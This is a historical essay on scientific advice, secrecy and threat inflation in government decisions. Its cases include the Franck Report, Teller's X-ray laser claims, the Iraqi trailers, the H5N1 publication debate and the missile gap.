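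In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) disclaimed any authority on national policy but said they were writing because they knew of a grave danger that most people did not know about. They argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because the basic physics was common knowledge and the Soviet Union probably had uranium. Other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw level. They warned that an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after" the first demonstration of nuclear weapons.

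The Franck Report argued that using the bomb on Japan without warning would make it hard to persuade anyone that the United States wanted such weapons banned. It therefore proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. Even if an international agreement was unlikely and an arms race inevitable, the report said, the United States should delay the start of the race and use the time to build up a stockpile.

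The Franck Report's forecast about rivals held up well, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The report was much less accurate about the American bomb. It predicted a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT "ten years hence", but the first test released about that much energy five weeks after the report.

Franck took the report to Washington, where one of Stimson's aides falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, according to the Nuclear Museum. He left it with an assistant. Compton attached a note criticising the report for ignoring "the probable net saving of many lives" and for not considering that the world would have no adequate warning if the bomb went unused. Stimson would thus have seen an objection that its authors had no chance to answer. Military censors also inked over parts of the text. One change reduced the bomb's stated destructive power from a million times that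 of a rocket bomb to a thousand times.

It is unclear whether Stimson read any of the Franck Report. Arms Control Wonk (2011) holds that he and his advisers found its recommendations unpersuasive. The report was also badly timed, because the Interim Committee had already recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning. On 16 June the Scientific Panel reported that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". But the panel shared part of Franck's concern, and in the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945) it recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China, before the bomb was used, that the work was well advanced.

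### Lindemann, Tizard and the bombing estimates

Some scientists do not need to lobby because they already have the leader's trust. Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist who became Lord Cherwell, was Churchill's friend and ran his Statistical Section, as The Past's *Churchill and the scientists* notes. In March 1942 he sent Churchill an estimate of what bombing German towns could achieve.

Lindemann assumed that each bomber would drop about 40 tons of bombs before it was lost, and that each ton landing on a built-up area would make 100 to 200 people homeless. He also assumed that factories would supply 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half their bombs hit the target areas, that would be 200,000 tons, enough to make 20 to 40 million people homeless. About 22 million people lived in Germany's 58 largest towns, so he concluded that most of them, around a third of Germany's population,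 would lose their homes.

The physicist and novelist C. P. Snow made the episode famous in his 1960 lectures, *Science and Government*. Lindemann's rival was Henry Tizard, a scientific adviser to the Air Ministry who had done much to develop radar. Snow said that Tizard found the estimate of destroyed houses five times too high, and that the physicist Patrick Blackett independently found it six times too high. The government went ahead anyway, and Snow said a survey after the war found the estimate ten times too high. Wilkie, in *Massacre by miscalculation*, says Snow told the story as a "morality play" with Tizard on the side of reason, but agrees that people knew of the mistake at the time.

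Langworth argues in *Frederick Lindemann* that critics have greatly overstated the influence of Lindemann, Churchill's friend. Several other scientific advisers, including Tizard and Solly Zuckerman, challenged Lindemann's figures, so Churchill's government had a second opinion. The dates also count against Snow's account, because the Air Ministry ordered its bombers to attack the morale of German civilians on 14 February, weeks before Lindemann sent his estimate. Snow and Blackett, who had sided with Tizard in 1942, did much to shape how later writers saw the dispute.

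Lindemann's estimate probably strengthened a policy that already existed. The episode is still a warning about private access, because Tizard could criticise the figures on paper but Lindemann could keep talking to the prime minister. Churchill would not have done better by always trusting Tizard, however, because Tizard was sceptical about the atomic bomb when Lindemann supported it.

### Teller and the X-ray laser

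By the 1980s Teller was famous for his part in developing the hydrogen bomb and had easy access to the White House. He was promoting the X-ray laser, a weapon under development at Lawrence Livermore, the nuclear weapons laboratory he had helped to found. A nuclear explosion in space would make thin rods emit beams of X-rays, each aimed at a different missile, before the blast destroyed the rods. Hecht, in *The History of the X-ray Laser*, dates the first successful underground test to November 1980. After President Reagan announced his missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), in March 1983, Teller wanted the laser at its centre.

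Another test succeeded on 16 December 1983. Six days later Teller wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, that three measurements were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Roy Woodruff, the Livermore manager responsible for the work, drafted a correction to claim only "solid qualitative agreement" and to state that the laser was not ready for engineering. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that he not send it, arguing that Keyworth was a physicist and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist".

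In 1983 Keyworth told the deputy national security adviser that Teller's commitment to X-ray lasers "tends to constrain his objectivity", in a memo held in the Reagan Library's *Teller, Edward Meeting with Poindexter 11/29/1983* (1983). In the same file, a White House staff member called the laser an "obsession" of Teller's but advised hearing him out, because his public support for missile defence was essential.

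Keyworth's scepticism did not stop Teller from taking his claims to other officials. On 28 December 1984 Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, and to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, about Super-Excalibur, a much brighter version of the X-ray laser. He told Nitze that "a single X-ray laser module the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Livermore had not yet tested that design in a nuclear explosion.

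In another draft letter, Woodruff called such a weapon "not impossible, but very unlikely". He wrote that even the original version, Excalibur, would not reach its planned brightness that century on current funding, but could with about $150 million a year. Batzel again preferred that he not send the letter, saying that Teller's letters contained plenty of qualifiers and that requests for money should go through the Energy Department. Woodruff instead briefed Nitze in person for two hours but left nothing in writing. He never discussed the laser with McFarlane.

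In April 1985 Teller's colleague Lowell Wood briefed CIA director William Casey using test results that Livermore later found to be wrong. GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) records that the laboratory gave the SDI office corrected figures in July 1985. Woodruff tried to get a meeting with Casey but could not.

On 11 June 1985, Keyworth (1985), in *Memorandum From the Science Advisor to the President*, warned the White House chief of staff about "rather startling claims" for a device whose feasibility was uncertain. That afternoon, Teller met President Reagan and McFarlane for about a quarter of an hour. Historians have found no minutes of the meeting, but Reagan wrote in his diary that Teller had reported on missile defence research and that the bad news was Congress cutting the money. He did not mention any doubt about whether the laser would work.

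### What the General Accounting Office found

Woodruff resigned his post in October 1985 and filed a grievance in 1987. He complained of "overly optimistic, technically incorrect" statements made to the country's top policymakers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987). Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, investigated.

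GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) partly supports each side. GAO confirmed that Woodruff had drafted the two corrections and that both went unsent because Batzel preferred that. But it found that Livermore's official briefings and papers, including Woodruff's own, contained claims similar to most of those he objected to. In January 1984, for instance, Woodruff wrote to Keyworth and others that two of the three measurements were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. The laboratory scientists GAO interviewed disagreed about whether the disputed statements were accurate.

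GAO compared Teller's statements with the laboratory's official ones, but it did not check the official statements or decide whether Teller was right. It also did not try to establish what anyone had said aloud. It found no official date for Super-Excalibur to compare with Teller's "within a few years". It did not search the laboratory's records for evidence supporting the desk-sized weapon, because that was only a possible use of an untested idea. Batzel had already told Congress in 1986 that there were "no data at this stage of the game" to support it.

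In 1989 GAO refused a congressman's request to retract its 1988 report. It wrote that some of the scientists might since have changed their minds, but that it had accurately reported what they said at the time. According to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*, GAO also stood by its conclusion that Teller's letters "were not unwarranted at the time". That goes further than the report, which contained no verdict on the letters.

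The Energy Department had also commissioned two reviews, and both reviewers concluded that Teller and Wood were optimistic and had spoken for themselves, not for the laboratory. One reviewer, John Foster, a former director of Livermore, added that the officials concerned did not feel misled, although people can be misled without knowing it. The other, George Dacey, thought Batzel had acted within his authority but that including more of Woodruff's views in writing would have made the record more complete.

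A panel of the American Physical Society spent 18 months studying beam weapons more broadly. In 1987 it estimated that scientists would need at least another decade of research just to decide whether such weapons could work, according to The Scientist's *The APS Report Weathers Its Critics*. Work on the bomb-driven laser ended when the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, without producing a weapon.

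### Telling a warning from a promise

Roosevelt in 1939 and Nitze in 1984 each received a letter from a famous physicist about a weapon that existed only in theory. Neither could rely on the physicist's fame to judge whether the letter was right. Asking who stood to gain would not have helped much either, because Szilard wanted money for uranium experiments and Livermore wanted it for laser tests.

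Officials could have asked Teller which parts of his claim had been measured. He would have had to separate the laser beam, which instruments had detected in underground tests, from Super-Excalibur, which was only a calculation. But the bomb Einstein warned Roosevelt about was also only a calculation at the time, so a president who insisted on measurements would have dismissed a correct warning.

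Officials would have done better to ask what the people doing the work would put in writing. Szilard was doing the uranium research himself and had drafted Einstein's letter. Woodruff, the manager in charge at Livermore, had a letter ready that called Teller's most dramatic claim very unlikely. He told Nitze this in person, but McFarlane would have had to ask. Asking would have helped less with Teller's more modest claims, because Livermore also promised Excalibur in the foreseeable future in its official plans, assuming funding that never came.

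A recipient could also ask what experiment might prove the adviser wrong, and how much could wait for its result. Roosevelt's committee began by buying uranium oxide and paying for experiments, so a false alarm would have cost little. Nitze, however, was preparing for arms talks with the Soviet Union, and a concession refused to protect a weapon that did not exist might have been hard to get back. On 28 December 1985, exactly a year after Teller wrote to Nitze, an underground test called Goldstone showed that the laser's beam was dimmer than Livermore had thought.

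## What secrecy does to technical advice

The government classified the results of the X-ray laser tests, so physicists outside the programme who doubted Edward Teller's claims could not check them against the data. Classification can also make a claim more convincing, because people tend to assume that secret information must be good. It can also silence people who have seen the evidence and disagree with the official account, because they cannot give their reasons without breaking their nondisclosure agreements.

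Secrecy can prevent outsiders from checking advice and can also give the advice extra weight, but these effects can occur separately. If an agency doesn't release an unclassified report, outsiders can't check it, but they don't give it extra weight either. An official who hints at secret evidence in an interview gains authority and gives critics nothing to examine. Losing outside checks does harm even when officials have good reasons for secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy and Error Correction in Open Source Intel* points out that when agencies restrict who can read their work, fewer people can find the mistakes in it.

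### How much a secret label adds

*The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on whether people infer quality from secrecy. In one, subjects read two real American policy papers from 1995, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, that took opposite sides on whether to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The researchers picked one at random to describe as previously classified and described the other as always public. According to their account, quoted in Schneier's *Secret Information Is More Trusted*, most subjects thought the supposedly classified paper was more accurate and better reasoned.

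Richey (2013) reports in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* that people rated the quality of secret information slightly higher than that of public information, with averages of 7.46 and 6.93 on a scale from 1 to 11. Richey expects intelligence professionals to have the same bias, but the experiments did not test them.

Because the researchers assigned the labels at random, the difference came from the label, not the content. The experiments therefore show that secrecy persuades people, but not whether real secrets are more accurate than public information, which they sometimes are.

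Some intelligence professionals doubt that secrets are generally more accurate than open information. In *Reexamining the Distinction Between Open Information and Secrets*, published in the CIA's journal, Mercado (2005) argued that open sources often equal or surpass classified ones on terrorism and weapons proliferation. A paper from the National Intelligence University (2023), which trains American intelligence officers, found that American intelligence agencies strongly prefer classified information, "at times to the detriment of accuracy". Both papers offer insiders' judgements, not measurements. Forecasting contests can test accuracy more directly by scoring predictions against events.

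### Justified secrecy and secrecy that protects a claim

Officials have good reason to withhold information that an adversary could use, such as an informant's name or the details of a dangerous technique. Jennifer Sims, an intelligence scholar quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, would keep work secret only when it gains or keeps an advantage in national security decisions.

Secrecy can also protect a weak claim from people who might refute it. President Obama's order on classification forbids officials to classify information to avoid embarrassment, but outsiders can rarely tell when someone has broken that rule because they can't see the material. They can still ask who could use the withheld part. If only a critic could, the secrecy is probably protecting the claim. Many documents also contain material an adversary could use, such as a source or method. Officials can withhold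 that material and release the conclusions and reasoning.

### The argument for deferring to officials

Officials who cannot publish their evidence often ask people to trust them because they have seen it. The full argument needs four premises:

1. Officials have seen relevant evidence that outsiders have not.
2. The evidence is good enough to change what a reasonable person would conclude from public information.
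3. Competent people have interpreted it and looked for mistakes.
4. What officials say in public matches what the evidence shows.

Outsiders should accept an official claim based on secret evidence if officials have more evidence than they do, the question depends mainly on that evidence, competent people have checked it, and the public statement matches it. Officials usually do have more evidence, but their access supports only the first of these conditions. Much of the knowledge relevant to a technical question is ordinary physics or biology, which outsiders may know better than officials do. Classification makes competent checking less likely because fewer people can do it. Nobody without access can confirm that the public statement matches the secret file.

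The argument's strength depends on how often officials would make the same claim if it were false. A listener should multiply the odds that the claim is true by

P(officials make the claim | it is true) ÷ P(officials make the claim | it is false).

Suppose a listener thinks a claim based on secret evidence is as likely to be true as false, and officials would make the claim nine times in ten if it were true. If they would make it only one time in ten if it were false, hearing it should make the listener 90 per cent confident. If political pressure or poor checking would lead them to make it six times in ten even if it were false, the listener should be only 60 per cent confident. A large secret file should raise the listener's confidence only if it makes officials less likely to make false claims.

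The best argument for deference is that only spying can answer some questions. *Intelligence and War* (Rovner, 2022) describes how, before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American and British agencies gave blunt public assessments of Russian intentions and released details of suspected plans to fabricate a pretext for war. People who believed the agencies turned out to be right. Outsiders could not have read Russian plans, and officials knew that events would soon test what they said. A false alarm would have damaged their governments' credibility, a risk that the NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, warns of whenever governments publish intelligence that proves wrong.

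Deference makes less sense when the question concerns a physical object that outside specialists could judge if officials let them see it.

### The Iraqi trailers

In February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, told the United Nations that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. After the invasion, coalition forces took possession of a suspicious trailer on 19 April. In May a senior Pentagon official, Stephen Cambone, said that American and British "technical experts" had found no use for it except making biological weapons, according to DVIDS's *Coalition Forces Have Iraqi Mobile Bioweapons Facility*. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted by The Spokesman-Review, later confirmed that two teams of military experts had reached that view about the trailers.

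Nine civilian scientists and engineers then examined that trailer and a second one in Baghdad on 25 and 26 May. Their summary, sent the next day, survives in the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Technical Engineering Exploitation of Iraqi Suspect BW-Associated Trailers* (2003). They concluded that the equipment, as it stood, "could not be used as a transportable biological production system". It seemed designed to make a gas chemically, and they could not rule out hydrogen. Their longer June report, the agency's *Technical Engineering Exploitation Report of Iraqi Suspect BW-Associated Trailers* (2003), noted that one compressor sat in what looked like an explosion-proof box, which makes sense for a flammable gas but not for growing microbes.

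The day after the team sent its summary, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) published a paper concluding the opposite. They wrote that the trailers were "probably" designed to produce biological weapons and called them the strongest evidence yet of an Iraqi programme, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Iraqi trailers called strongest evidence of biological weapons*. On 29 May President Bush said American forces had found the laboratories.

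The agencies had some excuse for the paper of 28 May. The new summary was a day old and contradicted two earlier teams. It described itself as preliminary, accepted that someone could modify the trailer for inefficient production, and assessed what the equipment could do rather than what Iraq had intended.

Officials' later statements are much harder to excuse. According to CBS News, the team finished a 122-page report soon after its summary, but the Pentagon shelved it and officials kept calling the trailers weapons factories for nearly a year. VOA News' *US Team Concluded Trailers in Iraq Not Mobile Weapons Labs* reports that a DIA spokesman denied that anyone had suppressed the findings. In September 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, which ran the official search for Iraqi weapons, judged that the trailers were "almost certainly intended" to make hydrogen for weather balloons.

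In this case officials had seen more evidence than outsiders, the evidence was good, and competent people had checked it. The argument for deferring to officials failed because the public claim did not match that evidence. As with the aluminium tubes that officials had cited as evidence of an Iraqi nuclear programme, the public heard little from the specialists who knew the equipment best. It is also unclear which adversary could have used the team's conclusions, since they concerned equipment captured from a government that had already fallen. The press did report the dispute in the summer of 2003. For example, the New York Times wrote on 9 August that the trailers might have made hydrogen. Cirincione (2003), a weapons analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, cited the article that month in a critique of the administration's claims.

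### The JASON report that Congress quoted

In May 2009 JASON gave the Pentagon a 60-page unclassified report on its basic research. The members wrote that important parts of the programme were "broken" and that "throwing more money at the problems will not fix them". They also found independent people with technical knowledge rarely reviewed the balance of the research.

On 31 August, the Pentagon's research office refused a request for the report but released a few paragraphs, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2009). These included an observation that two Chinese universities had overtaken Berkeley and Michigan as the main source of students who went on to do American doctorates. The office withheld the criticisms as "subjective evaluations, opinions and recommendations" that officials were still considering. The public learned of the criticisms that autumn because members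 of Congress quoted them in a report on the annual defence bill.

The office's reason has some merit, since advisers may write more frankly if they know officials can consider their advice before reporters see it. But this only supports delaying release, and it has nothing to do with adversaries. The office was also withholding criticism of research it oversaw. Anyone who trusted the Pentagon's account of its research because the Pentagon knew more would have been trusting officials whose own advisers had told them the research was failing.

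### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on how H5N1 bird flu might come to spread between mammals. White House staff were worried about security, and the health department asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, for advice. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board could not stop publication. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. The recommended secrecy was justified because it covered only what someone could misuse.

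The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised papers. This time it voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's in full after some scientific clarifications. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought the papers did not enable misuse in the near term and could help officials monitor outbreaks, and that the United States would damage international cooperation by withholding them. The minority thought Fouchier's paper was still dangerous and its benefits uncertain.

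After the papers were revised and before the vote, board members heard a classified briefing from the National Intelligence Council and the National Counterterrorism Center. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, described its effect as far as he could in *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim* (2012). He said many members came away with the impression that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse, while refusing to publish would probably have bad political consequences.

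Keim was more candid when U.S. senators questioned him in *Senate Hearing 112-535*. He said the members "pretty much had to take this assessment on faith" because they could not examine the data or the assumptions. The briefing was classified Secret, and the supporting evidence was classified at a higher level. He thought the briefing had "a great effect" on individual members and on the final decisions.

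The intelligence analysts may not have been able to check the science either. Vogel (2013), who studied the case in *Expert Knowledge in Intelligence Assessments*, concluded that they lacked adequate resources to evaluate experiments of this kind. Yet the scientists relied on them to judge the threat that the research might create.

In a leaked internal letter, Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted no, called the briefing one of the most "incomplete" and "useless" he had ever heard. He complained that it did not consider irresponsible researchers who might repeat the work without proper precautions. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) reported his criticisms in CIDRAP News, which Osterholm publishes. Amy Patterson of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the research, replied that many members had found the briefing "thorough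 and helpful", but she was not allowed to discuss the details, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). Anthony Fauci, a senior NIH official, told the senators that he disagreed with Osterholm because he trusted the director of national intelligence to tell the board what it needed to know. Osterholm could not answer this deference argument in public by describing what the briefers had left out.

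The board had other reasons besides the briefing to change its position. The researchers had clarified their results, which now looked less dangerous, and the government issued a new policy on such research during the meeting. Ken Berns, another member, gave a practical reason in *One Study, Two Paths* (2012): no agency would take on the job of passing the withheld details to the people who needed them. Six members heard the same briefing and still voted against publishing Fouchier's paper. People outside the room can't tell how many votes the briefing changed, or whether it should have changed any.

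### What a cleared outsider gains and loses

An outside expert who accepts a clearance can see some of the evidence, question the people who collected it and correct officials before they act. If the clearance is too low, as it was for the board, the expert appears to have examined evidence they were not allowed to see.

The expert can also no longer say which public claims are wrong. Suppose she hears five claims on the news and knows from secret files that one is false. If she denies that one, she reveals something about the files. She can't routinely confirm the true ones either, because people could then infer from her silence that the remaining one is false. It is safest to say nothing about any of them, but people may take that for agreement. Members of the trailer team faced this problem in 2003. Almost three years passed before one of them anonymously told the Washington Post that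 it had been clear "within the first four hours" that the trailers were not biological laboratories.

Officials can cite outside experts' approval. When Collins (2012) accepted the board's advice in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, he listed "relevant security information" among the things the board had considered. The board had accepted that information from another part of the government, but a reader might reasonably think that independent scientists had weighed and confirmed it.

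Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, saw the same problem from inside the board. In *H5N1* (2014), she recalled that secrecy led to inaccurate leaks and misunderstandings, which members could not correct without breaking their promise of confidentiality. She proposed replacing the board with a presidential commission with its own staff and budget, access to security information and the power to set its own agenda. Its members could then examine the evidence behind a briefing, but they would still need permission to tell the public what they found.

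## Threat inflation and how to tell it from honest error

Outsiders who cannot see the secret evidence for a danger often suspect officials of exaggerating it. Political scientists call such exaggeration threat inflation. Thrall and Cramer define it in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* (2009) as an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than "a disinterested analysis would justify". They note that several contributors to the book find this definition imperfect.

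Threat inflation is hard to tell from honest error because nobody has a disinterested analysis to compare an estimate with. The people who know enough to write one often work for an agency or a company with a stake in the answer. Later events do not settle the matter either, because an estimate can prove too high and still have been the best anyone could make. Thrall and Cramer report that realists, scholars who explain foreign policy mainly by states' search for security, doubt that anyone can usually tell at the time which estimates are implausible.

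A person can inflate a threat without lying. A chapter published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes a hypothetical speaker who warns a skier on a beginners' slope in New Hampshire about avalanches by telling stories of people buried in the Canadian Rockies. The stories are true, but the speaker leaves out how unlikely an avalanche is on that slope.

An honest overestimate proved too high but was reasonable given the evidence at the time. Worst-case planning means preparing for a danger because it would be disastrous, even if it is unlikely. A general who expects 50 enemy missiles but wants defences against 500 is planning for the worst, and he inflates the threat only if he lets people think he expects 500.

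Deliberate deception requires the speaker to know that a claim is false. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than American belief in Soviet power. Many Americans believed him, and their fear of a Soviet lead became known as the missile gap.

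### From bombers to missiles

The missile gap followed a false alarm about bombers. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a CIA collection on the affair, reprints the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of both. In July 1955, American attachés at a Moscow air show counted 28 of the new Bison bombers. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had built about twice that many, and the 1956 National Intelligence Estimate predicted that it could have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. The historian Timothy Naftali says the same planes flew past repeatedly, but Kaplan writes that nobody has confirmed this.

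CIA economists then studied the tail numbers in photographs of the planes. The numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29, so the factory was building bombers in batches of five, not the ten the Air Force had assumed. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* says that the agencies had once projected 700 to 800 heavy bombers. The Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus about 50 that it used as tankers.

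In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik. The agencies then dropped the high bomber figures but still believed that Soviet leaders wanted a force able to destroy American bombers on the ground. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number 500. The United States planned to have only 65 Atlas ICBMs ready by 1961.

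| Date of estimate | Date it refers to | All agencies | Air Force | Actual Soviet launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Mid-1961 | Up to 500 missiles | 500 missiles, as early as 1960 | 4 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 launchers | 185 launchers | 4 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1963 | 350–450 launchers | 640 launchers | 91 |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | Dissent predicting a faster build-up | 4 in mid-1961 |

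These figures come from Garthoff, the Arms Control Association and a CIA study by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter in Bird and Bird's collection. Sources differ slightly on how many missiles the Soviet Union had. Parkinson and Potter give four launchers in mid-1960 and mid-1961, and Day's *Of myths and missiles* gives four missiles. The Arms Control Association counts only two at the end of 1960. The difference hardly affects the size of the error, since the February 1960 estimate for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high if the true figure was four.

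In February 1960 the Air Force, which people often blame for the missile gap, gave a forecast for mid-1961 that was within the range the agencies gave jointly. Its forecasts were much higher than the others only for later years.

### Firm ground and thin evidence

In November 1968 Howard Stoertz, who had worked on the Soviet estimates during the missile gap controversy, wrote an internal history of it for the CIA's leaders. His summary survives in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). He wrote that the estimates had "grossly overestimated" the Soviet missile force and had contributed to the crisis, though he thought they had not caused it.

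He attached a briefing note that Sherman Kent, who headed the office responsible for the national estimates, had dictated in February 1961. Kent wrote that the analysts were on "reasonably firm ground" about how the Soviet missile performed. They had monitored nearly all the successful test flights and photographed the test range, so they could estimate the missile's range, accuracy and warhead weight. Many American scientists and engineers had checked this work. The CIA had consulted 40 outside advisers on missiles in 1958 and 1959.

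Kent described the evidence on production and deployment as "fragmentary and equivocal". The analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but felt they had to because the missile was so important to American security. Stoertz adds that the Pentagon needed numbers for its planning. Kent had meant the note for briefing Congress, but Stoertz called it an unpublished draft that someone had "just found".

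The outside experts were also much better at judging the missile than at predicting how many there would be. In August 1959 a panel under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft examined the evidence for the CIA. It correctly put the missile's weight at about 500,000 pounds and its warhead's at about 6,000. The panel had expected 20 to 30 test flights since its previous meeting, but there had been only 15, so it rightly concluded that the Soviet programme was not a crash effort. It still thought the Soviet Union might have as many as 400 to 500 missiles ready by late 1962.

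The missile flew well but was a poor weapon. It was huge and needed enormous support facilities, and crews could not keep it fueled for long. American analysts later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better design. Rocket engineers could learn a lot from test flights, but not what Soviet leaders had decided to build.

### From no evidence to a number

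Analysts reasoned that the Soviet Union could have deployed missiles even though they had no firm evidence that it had. They were right, because American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country. But being unable to rule out a large force gave them no reason to believe in any particular number of missiles, whether 50 or 500. They based their numbers on assumptions about what Soviet leaders wanted and could afford.

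A search that finds nothing is some evidence that there is little to find, and a more thorough search is stronger evidence. Suppose photographs cover a random tenth of the places where missile bases could be. The chance of missing all n bases is 0.9ⁿ, or 90 per cent for one base and about 12 per cent for 20. An analyst who had thought one base and 20 bases equally likely should now consider one base about seven times as likely as 20. Real coverage was not random and the Soviet Union hid its bases, so the evidence was probably weaker, but it still made a small force more likely.

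By April 1960 an interagency group had assessed about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed only the known test range and rated none of the others probable and four possible. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's guided missiles branch, had calculated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles might require up to 500,000 construction workers. Analysts could attribute a few missing bases to poor coverage, but Parkinson and Potter write that analysts could not explain away the absence of any sign of construction on that scale.

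The Air Force replied that the agencies were failing to collect the crucial evidence. Some intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, went further and claimed that the Soviet Union was hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. If analysts treat photographs that show no missiles as a sign of concealment, no photograph can count against the claim.

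### Possible and probable

The early estimates mostly described what the Soviet Union could build, but many people read them as predictions of what it would build. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that previous figures had dealt with "theoretical Soviet capability" and that the new estimate described the probable Soviet programme. Greg Thielmann, who wrote the Arms Control Association's article, calls the earlier comparison "apples and oranges" because it set the most the Soviet Union might build against what the United States planned to build.

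Gates's correction made senators suspicious. His predecessor had testified a year earlier that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Senator Lyndon Johnson wanted to know why "the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed", and his committees questioned Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence.

Confusion between the possible and the probable explains the public alarm better than it explains the analysts' mistake. Even the figure the agencies considered probable for mid-1961, 140 to 200 launchers, was at least 35 times the actual number.

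### What the British and the other services concluded

British intelligence had very similar, perhaps identical, raw evidence, but it estimated Soviet intercontinental missiles more accurately. The American numbers therefore did not follow from the evidence alone. Analysts in the two countries made different assumptions about what they could not see. However, British assumptions failed for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which Britain estimated fairly poorly for most of the same period, so its analysts did not simply have a better method.

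The American army and navy also reached lower figures than the CIA did from the same evidence. In August 1960 they expected about 50 Soviet launchers by mid-1961, and the following June they said there were only "a few". But they had an interest in low figures, because a small Soviet force would weaken the Air Force's case for a larger share of the budget. The navy's intelligence chief had also refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Kaplan says this history and the services' rivalry were among the reasons few people in the CIA or the Air Force took the low figures seriously, although they were closest to the truth.

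### The Gaither Report

In April 1957 the National Security Council ordered several studies of civil defence, according to the Office of the Historian. One of them, first led by H. Rowan Gaither, grew into a review of American defences against nuclear attack and involved more than ninety people. The group, officially the Security Resources Panel (1957), delivered what became known as the Gaither Report on 7 November, about five weeks after the launch of Sputnik.

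The panel wrote that the Soviet threat might become critical in 1959 or early 1960, when missiles could destroy SAC's bombers at their bases. It recommended increasing the first American ICBM force from 80 missiles to 600. Its most urgent measures would cost $19 billion over five years, and fallout shelters and other civil defences another $25 billion. The annual defence budget was then $38 billion. The panel admitted it had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities, but concluded the risk would be unacceptable unless the government acted at once.

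In *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence*, Dulles (1957) compared the report with his own testimony to senators and found that it added little information about Soviet capabilities. He had described only Soviet forces, while the panel had compared them with American forces and drawn up a timetable of relative strength. Stoertz later said much the same about the whole controversy, that intelligence officers had estimated the Soviet side and other people had used those estimates to claim a gap.

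Some of the panel's advice was useful even if its fears about missiles were exaggerated. The panel thought a surprise attack by Soviet bombers could already destroy most of SAC on the ground, so it proposed better radar, more airfields and keeping perhaps 500 American bombers ready to take off on warning. The Air Force dispersed its bombers and kept some in the air, though Kaplan notes it did so partly because these measures helped its case for more planes. The recommendation for 600 missiles depended much more on how many missiles the Soviet Union would have.

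When Congress reprinted the report, the Joint Committee on Defense Production (1976) wrote that few documents had influenced modern American strategic thinking as much.

### The 1960 election

The report was secret, but the press soon learned its main points. In August 1958 Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator who hoped to run for president, took Colonel Thomas Lanphier to see Dulles. Lanphier, who worked for the company that made the Atlas missile, Convair, claimed that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. An inquiry found no evidence for this and confirmed that the Soviet Union had tested only six ICBMs.

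Lanphier then noticed that the CIA's figures were inconsistent. In Convair's experience, a missele needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for service, so a country that had run six tests could hardly have 100 missiles in place by 1959 or 1960. Lanphier's employer would benefit from a large Soviet threat and his count of the tests was wrong, but he was right about the inconsistency. Over the following months, Dulles and his staff reluctantly concluded that the estimate had to be wrong.

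Symington and most other Democrats heard only the Air Force's figures. So did analysts at RAND, a research organisation that the Air Force sponsored, because the CIA stopped giving contractors the national estimates after 1958. RAND's analysts thought they were being cautious when they assumed that the Soviet Union would attack with 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500. They had no way of knowing that some agencies were predicting only 50.

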